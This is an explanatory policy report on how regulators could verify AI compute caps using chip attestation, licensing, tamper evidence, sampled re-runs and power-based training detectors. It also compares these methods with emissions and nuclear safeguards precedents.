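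A regulator could also use classifiers that try to recognise training from its effects, such as power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, reports that such classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. At that rate, a regulator that classified 10,000 jobs would get about 500 wrong. The result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested how the classifiers perform when an operator tries to disguise a job. They could help an inspector choose what to examine, but a regulator could hardly revoke a licence on their evidence alone.

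Finally, each report covers only one virtual machine, so the same server could be running a second one that sends no reports. Gloria Z calculates that in a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 FLOP per second, a hidden 1 percent of capacity would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 100 days. That is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The same hidden share would need more than 30 years to reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law. A regulator can therefore tolerate small amounts of unexplained capacity if its cap is high, but with a low cap it needs reports that account for almost everything on every chip.

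### Four designs compared

Engineers have proposed several ways to get stronger evidence, or to stop a chip from working without permission. The table compares four of them.

| Design | Readiness | Use on existing chips | What an inspector no longer has to do | What someone must still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing on data-centre GPUs | On sale for cloud security; not ready to verify large training runs for a regulator | Yes, if the chip already supports it | Visit a machine to see which software it started | Approve software versions and find machines that send no reports |
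| Workload certificates | Research; no vendor sells them | Perhaps, through software and firmware | Reconstruct from logs how a developer produced a model | Judge whether the certified work was legal and search for undeclared clusters |
| Guarantee processor | Research; roughly 4 to 8 years for a built-in version to displace older chips | Perhaps, with an added device and enclosure | Read confidential code and training records | Write the rules, approve updates, audit the design and inspect enclosures |
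| Operating licences | Some components exist; a version that resists physical attack needs research | Perhaps, if the owner installs new firmware | Travel to a site to shut down chips that have lost permission | Decide on renewals and deal with errors and appeals |

Companies already pay for confidential computing, which gives it a great advantage. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use it in AI products to assure customers that nobody at the company can read their data. Gloria Z hopes regulators can benefit from this demand, because a customer's app and a government auditor would check much the same report. Companies would then fix many of the technical problems for commercial reasons.

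The commercial product still falls short of what a regulator would need. Ansari rates commercial attestation as "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research, and rates the use of trusted execution environments to verify AI workloads for a regulator lower, as "requires R&D". Ansari's ratings come from a review of published work, not tests of the equipment. But CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, a hands-on evaluation by a security company, also concluded that confidential GPUs in the cloud need further improvement before they can give consistent, verifiable guarantees at scale.

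A frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs together, but Ansari writes, based on earlier work by Petrie and others, that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over several of them. Petrie and others also noted that NVIDIA planned to add support in its next generation, so the limitation may be out of date for the newest chips. A regulator should ask for a demonstration on a full cluster before relying on this support. It would also have to keep records of each site's equipment, since NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* requires a hardware profile for every deployment.

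A workload certificate would record more than which program started. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that chips sign a statement of how they produced a result. A certificate might identify the model, the input data and the output by their hashes, so that a verifier could trace a model's history without seeing the model itself. The chip could also certify that a developer ran a safety test and got the score it reported. For a licensing agency, this could replace much of the work of checking logs and interviewing engineers.

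A developer could undermine such a system by showing only the certificates that suit it. The proposal would address this with a permanent form of secure boot that stops the operator from deleting certificates or failing to make them. This would help with declared chips, but the authors acknowledge that an undeclared cluster would remain outside the system. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no vendor that sells such certificates for the outputs of AI models. Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning, but this doesn't certify the whole process. An agency should treat workload certificates as a research project when it plans its staffing.

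### A second processor to watch the first

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a separate device instead of relying on the AI chip's own reports. The design, called flexHEG, places a "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world. This processor can read the data and instructions that go in and out, and check them against a set of rules. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both processors and wipes their secret keys if someone tries to open it.

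The guarantee processors in a cluster could combine their records and certify a single conclusion, for example that a model took less than a given amount of compute to train. The regulator would learn that the developer had stayed under its cap without learning the exact total or how the model works. The owner could also allow the processors to block forbidden jobs.

The researchers want the design to be open source so that rival governments can examine it. They also suggest requiring each processor to install a firmware update regularly, perhaps every three months, or stop its AI chip from operating. This would keep the rules and security patches current, but someone would have to prepare, test and approve at least four releases a year for equipment worth billions of dollars. A faulty release could halt lawful work at many data centres at once.

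Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate how long a built-in version would take:

1 to 4 years to add it to the leading chip designs + 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier = 3.7 to 7.9 years

If a chip maker began serious work in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones between late 2030 and late 2034. The second part of the estimate assumes that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing quickly, and slower growth would keep old chips relevant for longer. Ansari cites a similar range from other researchers, 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment.

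Adding a device to existing servers would be quicker. It could go into a spare expansion slot or replace the network card, and a company other than the chip maker might be able to build it. But Petrie and Aarne note that an owner could more easily separate an added device from the chip it monitors. A secure enclosure might prevent this, though someone would have to fit one to every server and check that none had been missed.

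Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent, or 5 percent if regulation required it. One percent of a $10 billion data centre is $100 million, more than a fifth of the annual budget requested for BIS. Such a system would be an expensive way to save on inspectors' salaries, though it might still be worth buying for the quality of its evidence. Petrie and Aarne are confident that some version is feasible, but warn that early versions may have to be less secure and use simpler rules.

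### Licences that chips must renew

A regulator may be able to stop unauthorised use without knowing much about what a chip is running, by requiring the chip to hold a digital licence that expires. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call this offline licensing, because the chip can check its licence without a constant connection to the regulator.

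Representative Bill Foster wants to make such licences compulsory. In 2025 he told Reuters he was planning a bill to stop chips from booting unless they were properly licensed under export controls. The version he and his colleagues introduced only called for a study of the idea. In November 2026 Infobae reported that he would present a stricter proposal in 2027. It would require licences to operate advanced chips and make each chip verify its licence before connecting. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, would not let officials disable a diverted chip.

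*Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025) explains how the licences might work. At each start-up, a chip would compare the licence's expiry date with a clock that the owner could not alter, and it would not run if the licence had expired. Owners might renew every six months. The scheme depends on a start-up process that nobody can bypass, and Foster was unsure from NVIDIA's public documents whether a debugging mode could bypass it. He thought NVIDIA could probably address this in firmware.

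A start-up check would not affect a chip that was already running, so an owner could delay the consequences by not restarting it. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that avoids this problem. Thousands of small circuits across the chip would each hold an allowance that fell as the chip worked, and each circuit would stop when its allowance ran out. Ten thousand of these circuits, with 40,000 transistors each, would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. Ansari suspects that they would need to be larger to include proper protection against attack. A gentler scheme from RAND, a research institute, would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance.

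Petrie and Aarne think new firmware might add licensing to some existing chips. But it would work only on chips whose owners installed it, so it suits chips in licensed data centres much better than those smugglers have already diverted.

Foster sees renewal as a chance to enforce other duties. A company that had stopped filing reports would have to explain why before its chips could keep running. Petrie and Aarne similarly suggest making renewal depend on evidence that the chips have followed the rules. This could save officials from chasing late documents, because the company would have a strong reason to contact them first. It would also make each renewal a very high-stakes review. If 200 operators renewed twice a year and each review took two days, the reviews would take 800 days of work, or four staff-years, before any appeals.

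Slow reviews could shut down honest data centres. BIS took an average of 62 days to process export licences in 2025. At that pace, an operator with a six-month licence would have to apply for the next one about four months in, and a longer delay could leave it without a licence. The agency could issue renewals automatically unless an official objected, which would need far fewer staff but make the licence a weaker check. Foster's proposal also raises the question of which governments would issue the licences, since they could switch off other countries' chips.

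### When the owner can open the machine

All four designs rely on hardware held by the organisation the regulator is checking. Commercial trusted execution environments mainly protect a cloud customer from other customers and from administrators who control the server's software. They were not built for cases where the organisation being checked holds the hardware. Locked cages and cameras keep most people away from the hardware, but the company that owns the data centre has the keys. RAND researchers, quoted by Ansari, say that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Security researchers have published weaknesses in several commercial trusted execution environments, some of which an attacker with physical access could exploit.

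Sceptics conclude that a regulator cannot rely on a chip's signature when its owner has the time, money and motive to tamper with it. The usual reply is that the hardware only has to be tamper-evident, meaning that tampering leaves a trace an inspector can find later. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices undetected. Ansari compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of cheating at nuclear sites but cannot physically prevent it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that inspections and cameras could serve the same purpose for chips that are not secure enough by themselves.

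Occasional visits can be surprisingly effective because an inspector doesn't have to examine every chip. If a company has tampered with 1 percent of its chips and an inspector examines 300 at random, the chance of missing all of them is:

0.99^300 ≈ 5 percent

The inspector would therefore catch the company about 95 percent of the time, whether it had 10,000 chips or a million. At five minutes a chip, the work would take 25 hours, or about three working days. The 95 percent figure holds only if tampering always leaves a visible trace, the inspector chooses the sample, and the company cannot swap or repair chips beforehand. If only one chip in a thousand had been altered, the inspector would need to examine about 3,000 to have the same chance of catching the company, though so few altered chips could do little secret training by frontier standards.

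This works well for a company that needs its licence, because it could lose far more from a broken seal than it gained by cheating, and the regulator can order it to admit inspectors. Ansari expects companies that cheat to prefer easier methods, such as modifying badly protected firmware, disguising their jobs or exploiting mistakes in how a chip checks its licence. A regulator of domestic companies should therefore worry more about complete coverage and sound software than about laboratory attacks on chips. Once tamper-evident hardware exists, the regulator could plausibly replace permanent inspectors with a few days of sampling a year at each site.

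The argument is weaker against a state. A government could delay the inspectors, or let them in and use a specialised laboratory to hide its work. Ansari argues that even a state would find it uneconomical to open and alter thousands of chips one by one, which again favours sampling. The greater danger is that a state compromises the design or the factory, because every chip in a production run could then have the same flaw even if its seal is intact. To find the flaw, inspectors would have to cut open sample chips and compare them with the approved design, which takes rare expertise and goes beyond checking seals.

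A state that had decided to leave an agreement could also break the seals openly and use the chips as it liked. Tamper evidence doesn't help with smuggled chips either, since BIS cannot send an officer to examine a seal in a data centre that it doesn't know about or cannot enter.

For these cases, Petrie and Aarne say the enclosure must permanently disable the chip if someone tampers with it, before the attacker can get past the rules. This would be harder to build than a seal, and mistakes would cost more. A seal that breaks by accident leads to an inspection, while a faulty sensor in a self-disabling enclosure could destroy an honest owner's chip. The regulator would then need engineers to find out what happened, and probably lawyers to settle who should pay.

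## Adding up compute against a cap

A small legal training run and a large illegal one can use the same software, so a regulator enforcing a compute cap has to measure how much computation took place. Compute accounting does this by subtraction:

capacity = number of chips × operations per second × time

unexplained compute = capacity − verified uses

Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second. Over 30 days, its capacity is:

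20,000 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

If the operator declares 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP of work and the regulator verifies all of it, about 0.7 × 10^25 remains unexplained. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP per training run, that is too little for a secret run to exceed the cap. But a developer can pause a run and resume it later, and after a second month like the first, the unexplained total is about 1.4 × 10^25, which is enough. The regulator therefore has to carry the unexplained compute forward from month to month. It also has to watch declared runs near the cap, because a developer that had openly used 0.9 × 10^25 on a model would need just over 0.1 × 10^25 of the unexplained compute to exceed it.

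An honest operator whose chips stood idle 13 percent of the time would fail the same test in the second month. The regulator therefore needs either evidence that the chips were idle or a rule limiting how long unexplained compute stays in the ledger. If unexplained compute stayed there for a year, it would have to average less than 0.083 × 10^25 a month, so the operator would have to account for more than 98 percent of its capacity. With a cap of 10^26, accounting for 84 percent would be enough. The amount of evidence the regulator must examine therefore depends heavily on the cap relative to the size of the data centre.

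### Chips that run below their peak

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak speed that it achieves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, puts utilisation anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, with training runs commonly reaching about 50 percent.

At 40 percent utilisation, the data centre in the example could do only 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a month, and the same declared jobs would come to 1.8 × 10^25. The unexplained compute falls to about 0.27 × 10^25 FLOP a month, which would take four months to pass the cap. If the regulator instead compared the declared jobs with the chips' theoretical peak, it would find 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained and might accuse an honest operator of hiding a run more than three times the cap.

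One of three methods that Baker and colleagues describe avoids this mistake by counting chip-hours:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilisation)

The data centre has 14.4 million chip-hours a month. At 40 percent utilisation, the declared work accounts for 12.5 million of them and leaves 1.9 million. If the regulator assumes too low a utilisation, an efficient operator can finish its declared work early and secretly use the spare hours. If the regulator assumes 50 percent to avoid this, but the operator really gets 40, the declared work accounts for only 10 million chip-hours. The other 4.4 million could perform 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost three times what the true remainder could. Baker and colleagues suggest helping operators reach the assumed efficiency, but that would add work for the engineers the regulator finds hardest to hire.

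The other two methods rely on physical measurements. The regulator can estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, or check that the power pattern at each moment matches a job it has already verified.

### Declared and undeclared work

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two parts. The regulator has to confirm that declared work happened as described and followed the rules. It also has to show that no undeclared work ran in the data centres it knows about, and that nobody has a data centre it doesn't know about. Compute accounting can show that nothing else ran in known data centres, but only if somebody has already confirmed that the declared work is real. Otherwise an operator could use invented jobs to account for the compute that undeclared work used.

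Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a DeepMind language model, proposed an early design for this. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and developers would keep records showing how their training had produced it. Inspectors would check snapshots from a sample of chips against these records, while governments would track chip sales to prevent secret stockpiling.

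Shavit's design needs chips that keep trustworthy logs, but newer proposals try to work with the chips already installed. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper, proposes a system that engineers could fit quickly to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable that carries information into or out of a cluster, to compute a hash of everything that passes. An auditor can later demand the original data and check it against the hash. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related system, in which the operator must show that randomly chosen outputs match what permitted computation would have produced. The closer the match, the less the operator could have used those outputs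 to smuggle out the results of secret work.

### Re-running a sample

Hashes fix the records in place, but they do not show that the records are true. For that, the regulator can repeat some of the work. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of a model partway through training. A partial re-run uses them as follows:

1. The operator hands over hashes of its checkpoints, data and code.
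2. The regulator randomly picks some segments of training, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
3. A cluster that both sides trust starts from the first checkpoint, repeats the computation and compares its result with the second.
4. If they differ by more than an agreed margin, someone finds out why.

For a model that is serving customers, the regulator can repeat a random sample of prompts instead.

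If a share *f* of the segments is false and the regulator re-runs *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of segments are false, re-running 299 segments gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one. As with sampling chips for broken seals, the number of re-runs needed does not depend on the size of the fleet.

The cap determines how small a falsehood the regulator needs to catch. In the full-speed example, the operator already has about 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained. To complete a secret run of 10^25 FLOP in the first month, it would have to invent work to account for another 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 7 percent of its declared work. The regulator would need only 42 re-runs to have a 95 percent chance of catching this.

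The computation needed for each re-run does depend on the size of the job. Suppose all 20,000 chips are training one model and save a checkpoint every ten minutes, dividing a month of training into 4,320 segments. Repeating 299 segments would take about 7 percent of the original computation, or about 1,400 chips running all month. Repeating 42 would take about 190 chips. Saving checkpoints more often would reduce the computation for each re-run but require more storage.

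Staffing grows much more slowly than the number of chips. If an analyst spent 20 minutes on each of 299 re-runs a month, the work would take about 100 hours a month, or three-quarters of a full-time job, whether the developer had 5,000 chips or 500,000. Staffing does grow with the number of developers, because each needs its own sample. If the regulator spread 299 re-runs across ten developers of equal size, it would have only a 26 percent chance of catching one that had falsified 1 percent of its records. The regulator would also need engineers to run the trusted cluster and get each developer's software working on it.

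Two prototypes from late 2026 suggest that the computing side can be largely automated. *SciCheck* (2026) checks scientists' claims to have trained a model. It must re-run 29 segments to catch at least 95 percent of runs in which a tenth of the work is invented, which takes one to four seconds because the models are tiny. *ReplayAudit* (2026) checks fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further. Its software repeated 300 training steps of a model with 14 billion parameters and matched the original exactly. In 15,000 simulated trials with honest records, it raised no false alarms.

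In another test, *ReplayAudit* used a public source of random numbers to choose 3 of 20 segments and caught an invented training step. If only one segment were false, a sample of that size would include it just 15 percent of the time, so the test is stronger evidence for the comparison method than for relying on a small sample. A frontier run is also far larger than either prototype's run and uses thousands of chips at once.

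### How a sample can mislead

The formula assumes that the operator cannot predict which segments the regulator will choose and that a false segment always fails, but neither is guaranteed. The operator must commit to its records before the regulator chooses, or it could do the selected work honestly afterwards. The forger in *SciCheck*'s trials was easy to catch because it submitted the same checkpoint as the start and end of each invented segment. Even so, one forged run passed when the check landed on a segment where the forger had really computed 35 of the 50 steps, which kept the error within the accepted margin.

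Baker and colleagues list subtler attacks. An operator could join records from different training runs, leaving false transitions at only a few points that a random sample would probably miss. The regulator can look for these by running a test that takes little compute on every segment. An operator could also submit "training" code that copies in weights prepared earlier. Requiring a random starting point and a random order of data makes this harder, but researchers have done only limited testing of such defences.

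The most relevant trick for a compute cap is to exaggerate how much work a job took. An operator might declare the same job twice, or include useless calculations in its code that it never performed. Either would let it falsely account for chip-hours it had used for something else. Software can search for duplicates, but Baker and colleagues think useless calculations are harder to catch. An AI model could examine the code for them, though an engineer would still have to judge whether an odd calculation was useless.

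Honest work can also fail a check, because different chips, or the same chip on different occasions, can give slightly different results for the same calculation. The regulator can remove this variation, sometimes at considerable cost, or set a margin of error that allows for it. If the margin is too narrow, staff will spend time investigating rounding errors.

The trusted cluster does not exist yet either. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), data-centre verification is possible within a few years if governments make serious efforts. One scheme the paper describes would need special verification hardware in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides had checked.

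### Recognising training from outside

Re-runs test only the work an operator has declared. To find undeclared work, a regulator can look for physical signs of training. Several experiments in 2026 tested detectors against deliberately disguised training, which has begun to fill the gap Ansari identified.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings such as power, temperature and memory use once a second from sensors built into NVIDIA chips. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on these readings and tried to fool it with 20 kinds of disguise. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around a chip's power cable so they did not have to trust the operator's software.

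*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also used a probe but gave the detector no examples of training. Kimpson recorded the chip doing its declared work and flagged anything that looked different. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single meter for a whole facility. Its program looks for the rhythm of large training runs, which alternate between calculation and communication about once a second.

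| Study | Measured on | Result without disguise | Hardest disguise tested | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of GPU | 98.2% accuracy; flags 3.06% of other jobs as training | As low as 43% detection | Sensors the operator can't falsify; does not slow the chips |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 GPU | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detection, or at least 98% with an extra rule | A probe on the power cable and access to the site |
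| Kimpson | One H200 GPU | At least 99.9% of five-second windows; one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | At least 99.9% of windows, if the recordings are sound | A probe, plus recordings of every kind of declared work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility | At least 96% detection with 1% false alarms | As low as 27% of five-minute windows, but 87% of runs over a day | One meter taking at least two readings a second |

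Even an imperfect detector can limit what a secret training run achieves, because disguising the run makes it less efficient. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. In small-scale training, the best disguise against the facility meter increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 percent. With that disguise, 0.7 × 10^25 unexplained FLOP would achieve only as much as 0.2 to 0.35 × 10^25 FLOP of undisguised training.

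Scaling from one chip to a whole data centre is difficult. Kimpson's monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, monitors on all 20,000 chips would send the regulator about 55,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but false alarms would have to become much rarer. A single facility meter would produce far fewer, but in the simulation the main training run accounted for 90 percent of the AI work's peak power, and the meter might easily miss a run using only the unexplained 13 percent of capacity.

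Kimpson's method also requires people to supervise the recordings. If the operator secretly trains a model while the regulator is recording its "permitted" work, the detector learns to accept training. In one test, 90 seconds of training (18 five-second windows) was enough to hide one kind of secret run completely. The detector still recognised ordinary training and raised no alarms on declared work, so a simple test would not have revealed the fault. The regulator would therefore also have to test the detector with well-disguised examples. Recordings made on one day worked poorly on others, so the regulator would need several recording sessions for each kind of work.

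### How much a power meter can measure

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows why it works badly to convert electricity use directly into FLOP without classifying the work first. The energy needed for one operation varies with the numbers involved and the precision of the calculation. An operator can therefore declare work that uses a lot of energy, do it with less, and use the saved energy for something else.

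They calculated how much hidden work a meter could fail to exclude on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, as a share of its capacity. The answer is the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26

time limit = 2 × (1 − h)

Here *h* is the share of capacity taken up by declared work. A declared operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the cheapest hidden one uses 0.51. The 0.26 reflects uncertainty about the power the chip draws for other purposes, and the 2 is there because hidden work can use a number format that runs twice as fast. As declared work increases, its energy use can mask more hidden work, but less time is left to run that work. The worst case is at *h* = 0.42, where both limits are about 1.16, so the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's normal capacity.

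That figure is pessimistic, since the least demanding hidden operations are multiplications by zero, which would not train anything. In a test, however, the researchers hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity. Re-running the declared work would reduce the theoretical maximum to 34 percent, but only if the regulator could also observe the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method yet allows. Without the clock speed, the maximum stays near 100 percent.

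Under all the restrictions the researchers considered, including assumptions about what kind of work the operator was hiding, the maximum falls to 5.9 percent. If the same share applied to the 20,000-chip data centre, about 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP could go undetected each month, enough to pass the cap in four months. However, the researchers measured individual chips and did not extend the limit to a whole facility. For now, a power meter is better used to support re-runs than to replace them.

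### Recomputation and reinforcement learning

Even an honest developer and a competent regulator can disagree about how much compute a run used. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If the regulator credits only the declared figure, the remaining 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP looks suspicious even though the work was honest. But if it accepts the developer's word about the extra work, the developer could hide other work this way.

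The law should specify whether a cap counts repeated operations. The regulator can then measure the ratio of total to unique operations in a sample of re-runs, or limit the ratio developers may use. A strict limit would be easier to check but would make training much less efficient.

Reinforcement learning creates a bigger problem. In this type of training, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. The attempts are inference, the same kind of computation that serves customers. Suppose a run uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 80 percent of it on attempts. A classifier that counted only the weight updates as training would give a total of 0.3 × 10^25, well below the cap. The regulator would have to link the attempts to the updates, probably using the developer's records.

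Those records are also harder to check because the model produces its own training data as it trains. The regulator cannot require a random order for data that does not exist yet, so it loses one of the best defences against false records. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the model generated the data, but this may need more expert review than checking ordinary training does.

### Split runs and hidden data centres

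A developer could also divide a run among several cloud companies. If it used 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP at each of four companies, each would see a job well under the limit, although the total would be 1.6 × 10^25. The regulator therefore needs a ledger for each developer as well as each data centre. Software can add up the entries, but someone may have to find out whether four customers with different names have the same owner. If one of the data centres is abroad, the regulator may also need another government's records.

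Rahman and Tajdari cite Seferis and Fist's argument that split runs are detectable if each cloud company can recognise training on its own chips. They warn that this defence fails if customers can disguise the work. The weak results against the hardest disguises therefore matter for cloud companies as well as inspectors.

Compute accounting cannot cover chips missing from the ledger. At 40 percent utilisation, 2,000 undeclared chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about five months. The paper on fingerprinting clusters leaves this problem out of scope. Chip registries and location checks can help, but they miss hardware that nobody registered or that smugglers diverted.

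Baker and colleagues propose using whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies to detect hidden sites. Large AI projects usually involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a violation. These methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined operator with loyal staff. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies to send various employees to the regulator's office regularly, so that a whistleblower's visit would not stand out. One official would need about 19 working days to see 300 employees once for half an hour each.

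## What happened when other regulators replaced inspectors with instruments

The staffing estimates for compute accounting are based on prototypes and arithmetic, because no government enforces a compute cap yet. Regulators of power stations and nuclear material have relied on instruments for decades, and their records give a better idea of how instruments change the work of a regulator's staff. Volkswagen's diesel cars show how testing can fail, since they passed official tests for years while exceeding emissions limits on the road.

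### A pollution cap run by fewer than 50 people

The closest precedent for a compute cap is the US Acid Rain Program, which has limited sulphur dioxide from power stations since 1995. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues a fixed number of allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions, and companies can trade them. At the end of the year, a company must hold enough allowances to cover what it emitted.

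*The U.S. Acid Rain Program* (Napolitano, Schreifels and colleagues, 2007) reports that fewer than 50 EPA employees ran the entire programme. The programme covered about 3,550 generating units in 2006, more than 70 per employee, and over 99 percent of units complied with the allowance rule in an average year. These figures come from the officials in charge and leave out state inspectors and contractors. They also don't show a reduction in staff, because the programme was designed around monitors and had no earlier inspectorate to shrink.

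The power companies do most of the measuring. Coal-fired units must have monitors that sample the gas in the smokestack, and the companies report hourly emissions to the EPA. They test the monitors daily against reference gases of known concentration, and quarterly at three concentrations. Once or twice a year, testers measure the emissions by a separate method and compare the results. EPA software runs thousands of checks on the data and rejects files with critical errors.

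This moved a lot of labour out of the agency. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Effectively Screens Air Emissions Data from Continuous Monitoring Systems* (2019) examined 77 units. They had reported 887 of the comparisons with a separate method in 27 months, or about five per unit each year. The people who did this work aren't counted among the EPA's 50.

Most of the EPA's own staff certified and audited monitors and data, or helped companies comply. Processing trades of millions of allowances a year took less than one full-time employee.

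Much of the saving came from the way Congress wrote the law. The EPA did not have to approve a company's plan for cutting emissions or review its trades. For each excess ton it emitted, a company automatically owed a penalty ($3,152 in 2006) and lost an allowance, so officials rarely had to argue about the punishment. The rules also penalised poor data, because companies that used less accurate methods had to assume higher emissions, and longer gaps in the record counted against them more heavily. *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program*, by Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, lists a complete data record among the programme's basic requirements.

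Complying also cost remarkably little in the first year, partly because prices for low-sulphur coal were falling, according to Swift (1996), a lawyer at the Environmental Law Institute. Power companies therefore had less reason to cheat than an AI developer might have if a cap kept it from training a better model than its rivals.

### What the automated checks missed

The inspector general's auditors recalculated more than 234,000 test results and found that the data supported every reported pass or fail, so by this measure the software worked very well. About 2.4 percent of the records named the wrong one of two passing standards, but this did not make the emissions data invalid.

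However, the software could only examine what companies had reported. Someone had to visit a facility to find out whether its monitors were set up and maintained properly. Between January 2016 and June 2018, the EPA and its contractor audited 16 of more than 1,000 facilities. At that rate, visiting them all once would take over 150 years. The EPA had expected state agencies to help, but nine of the ten that the auditors contacted were not doing these audits, and the tenth had not done any recently.

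The 16 visits produced 50 recommendations, nearly all about problems that nobody would have found without visiting. Most concerned out-of-date plans, maintenance logs and the figures that companies substituted for missing data. The recommendations don't suggest the emissions totals were badly wrong, but the EPA made too few visits to be sure.

More visits would not have cost much. The EPA was spending about $60,000 a year on six to eight audits, or roughly $10,000 each. States had once committed to auditing 10 percent of their facilities every year, which nationally would have meant about 100 audits at a cost of around $1 million. An AI regulator that saves money by using instruments should protect its budget for site visits from the start, because good automated results make the visits look unnecessary.

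The reference gases also needed checking, because a monitor tested against a faulty gas would give wrong readings and still pass its daily test. In 2009 the EPA's inspector general reported that the agency had no reasonable assurance that the gases were accurate. The EPA responded with another programme, in which laboratories test the gases.

### Cameras and seals at nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. It leaves cameras, radiation detectors and seals at nuclear sites to record what happens between inspections. Since 1998, some of this equipment has sent its data straight to headquarters.

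The IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010, a modest saving of about 1.4 staff-years. The total time inspectors spend in the field has not fallen since then. It was about 13,000 days in 2014 (IAEA 2015) and 14,302 days in 2023, when the IAEA was monitoring 165 facilities remotely. The number of sites and the scope of inspections had grown over the years, so the total might have been higher without the equipment. Inspectors may also have used the time they saved for other checks.

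Changing the rules has a stronger record of reducing inspections than adding instruments. Once the IAEA has concluded that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it can apply "integrated safeguards", which allow less frequent visits. For spent fuel at many power reactors, for example, inspections could go from quarterly to annual. A 2004 estimate put the saving at about 5 percent of all inspection days, and about 20 percent at reactors and the plants that make their fuel. In the IAEA's records since 1980, inspection days have tended to fall as more countries qualified, but not as the agency added remote data streams. Before a country qualifies, however, the IAEA usually has to inspect it more intensively for several years.

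Canada has integrated safeguards and a great deal of equipment. *Canada's safeguards readiness for small modular and advanced reactors* (2024) describes a significant fall in inspection effort, although Canada still receives the third most inspection of any state. Part of the reason is its CANDU reactors. Most reactors have to shut down to refuel, which outsiders can see, but a CANDU can refuel while running. Whitlock and Trask (2011) explain that the IAEA therefore has to verify daily fuel movements, as well as frequent transfers of used fuel to dry storage. A data centre that switches between jobs all day presents a similar problem.

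The IAEA is now adding equipment to track the used fuel. Kanasewich, in *Canada's Experience with Safeguards-By-Design (SBD) for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)*, says this may reduce the need for about 30 unannounced inspections a year. The project will take five years and cost several million dollars. If each inspection took two people three days, the 30 inspections would take 180 person-days, or just under one staff-year. The equipment is hard to justify on salaries alone, though it can monitor every transfer, while an inspector sees only some of them.

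Installation has also been harder than the reactors' common design suggests. They entered service over about 20 years, and the design changed during that time, so each site needs different equipment. Engineers also have to make sure the equipment doesn't interfere with the plant's safety, and the IAEA, the Canadian regulator and the operators must agree on who pays. Kanasewich argues for designing safeguards into new reactors instead. AI regulators who want to fit network devices or power probes to existing data centres should expect similar negotiations at each site.

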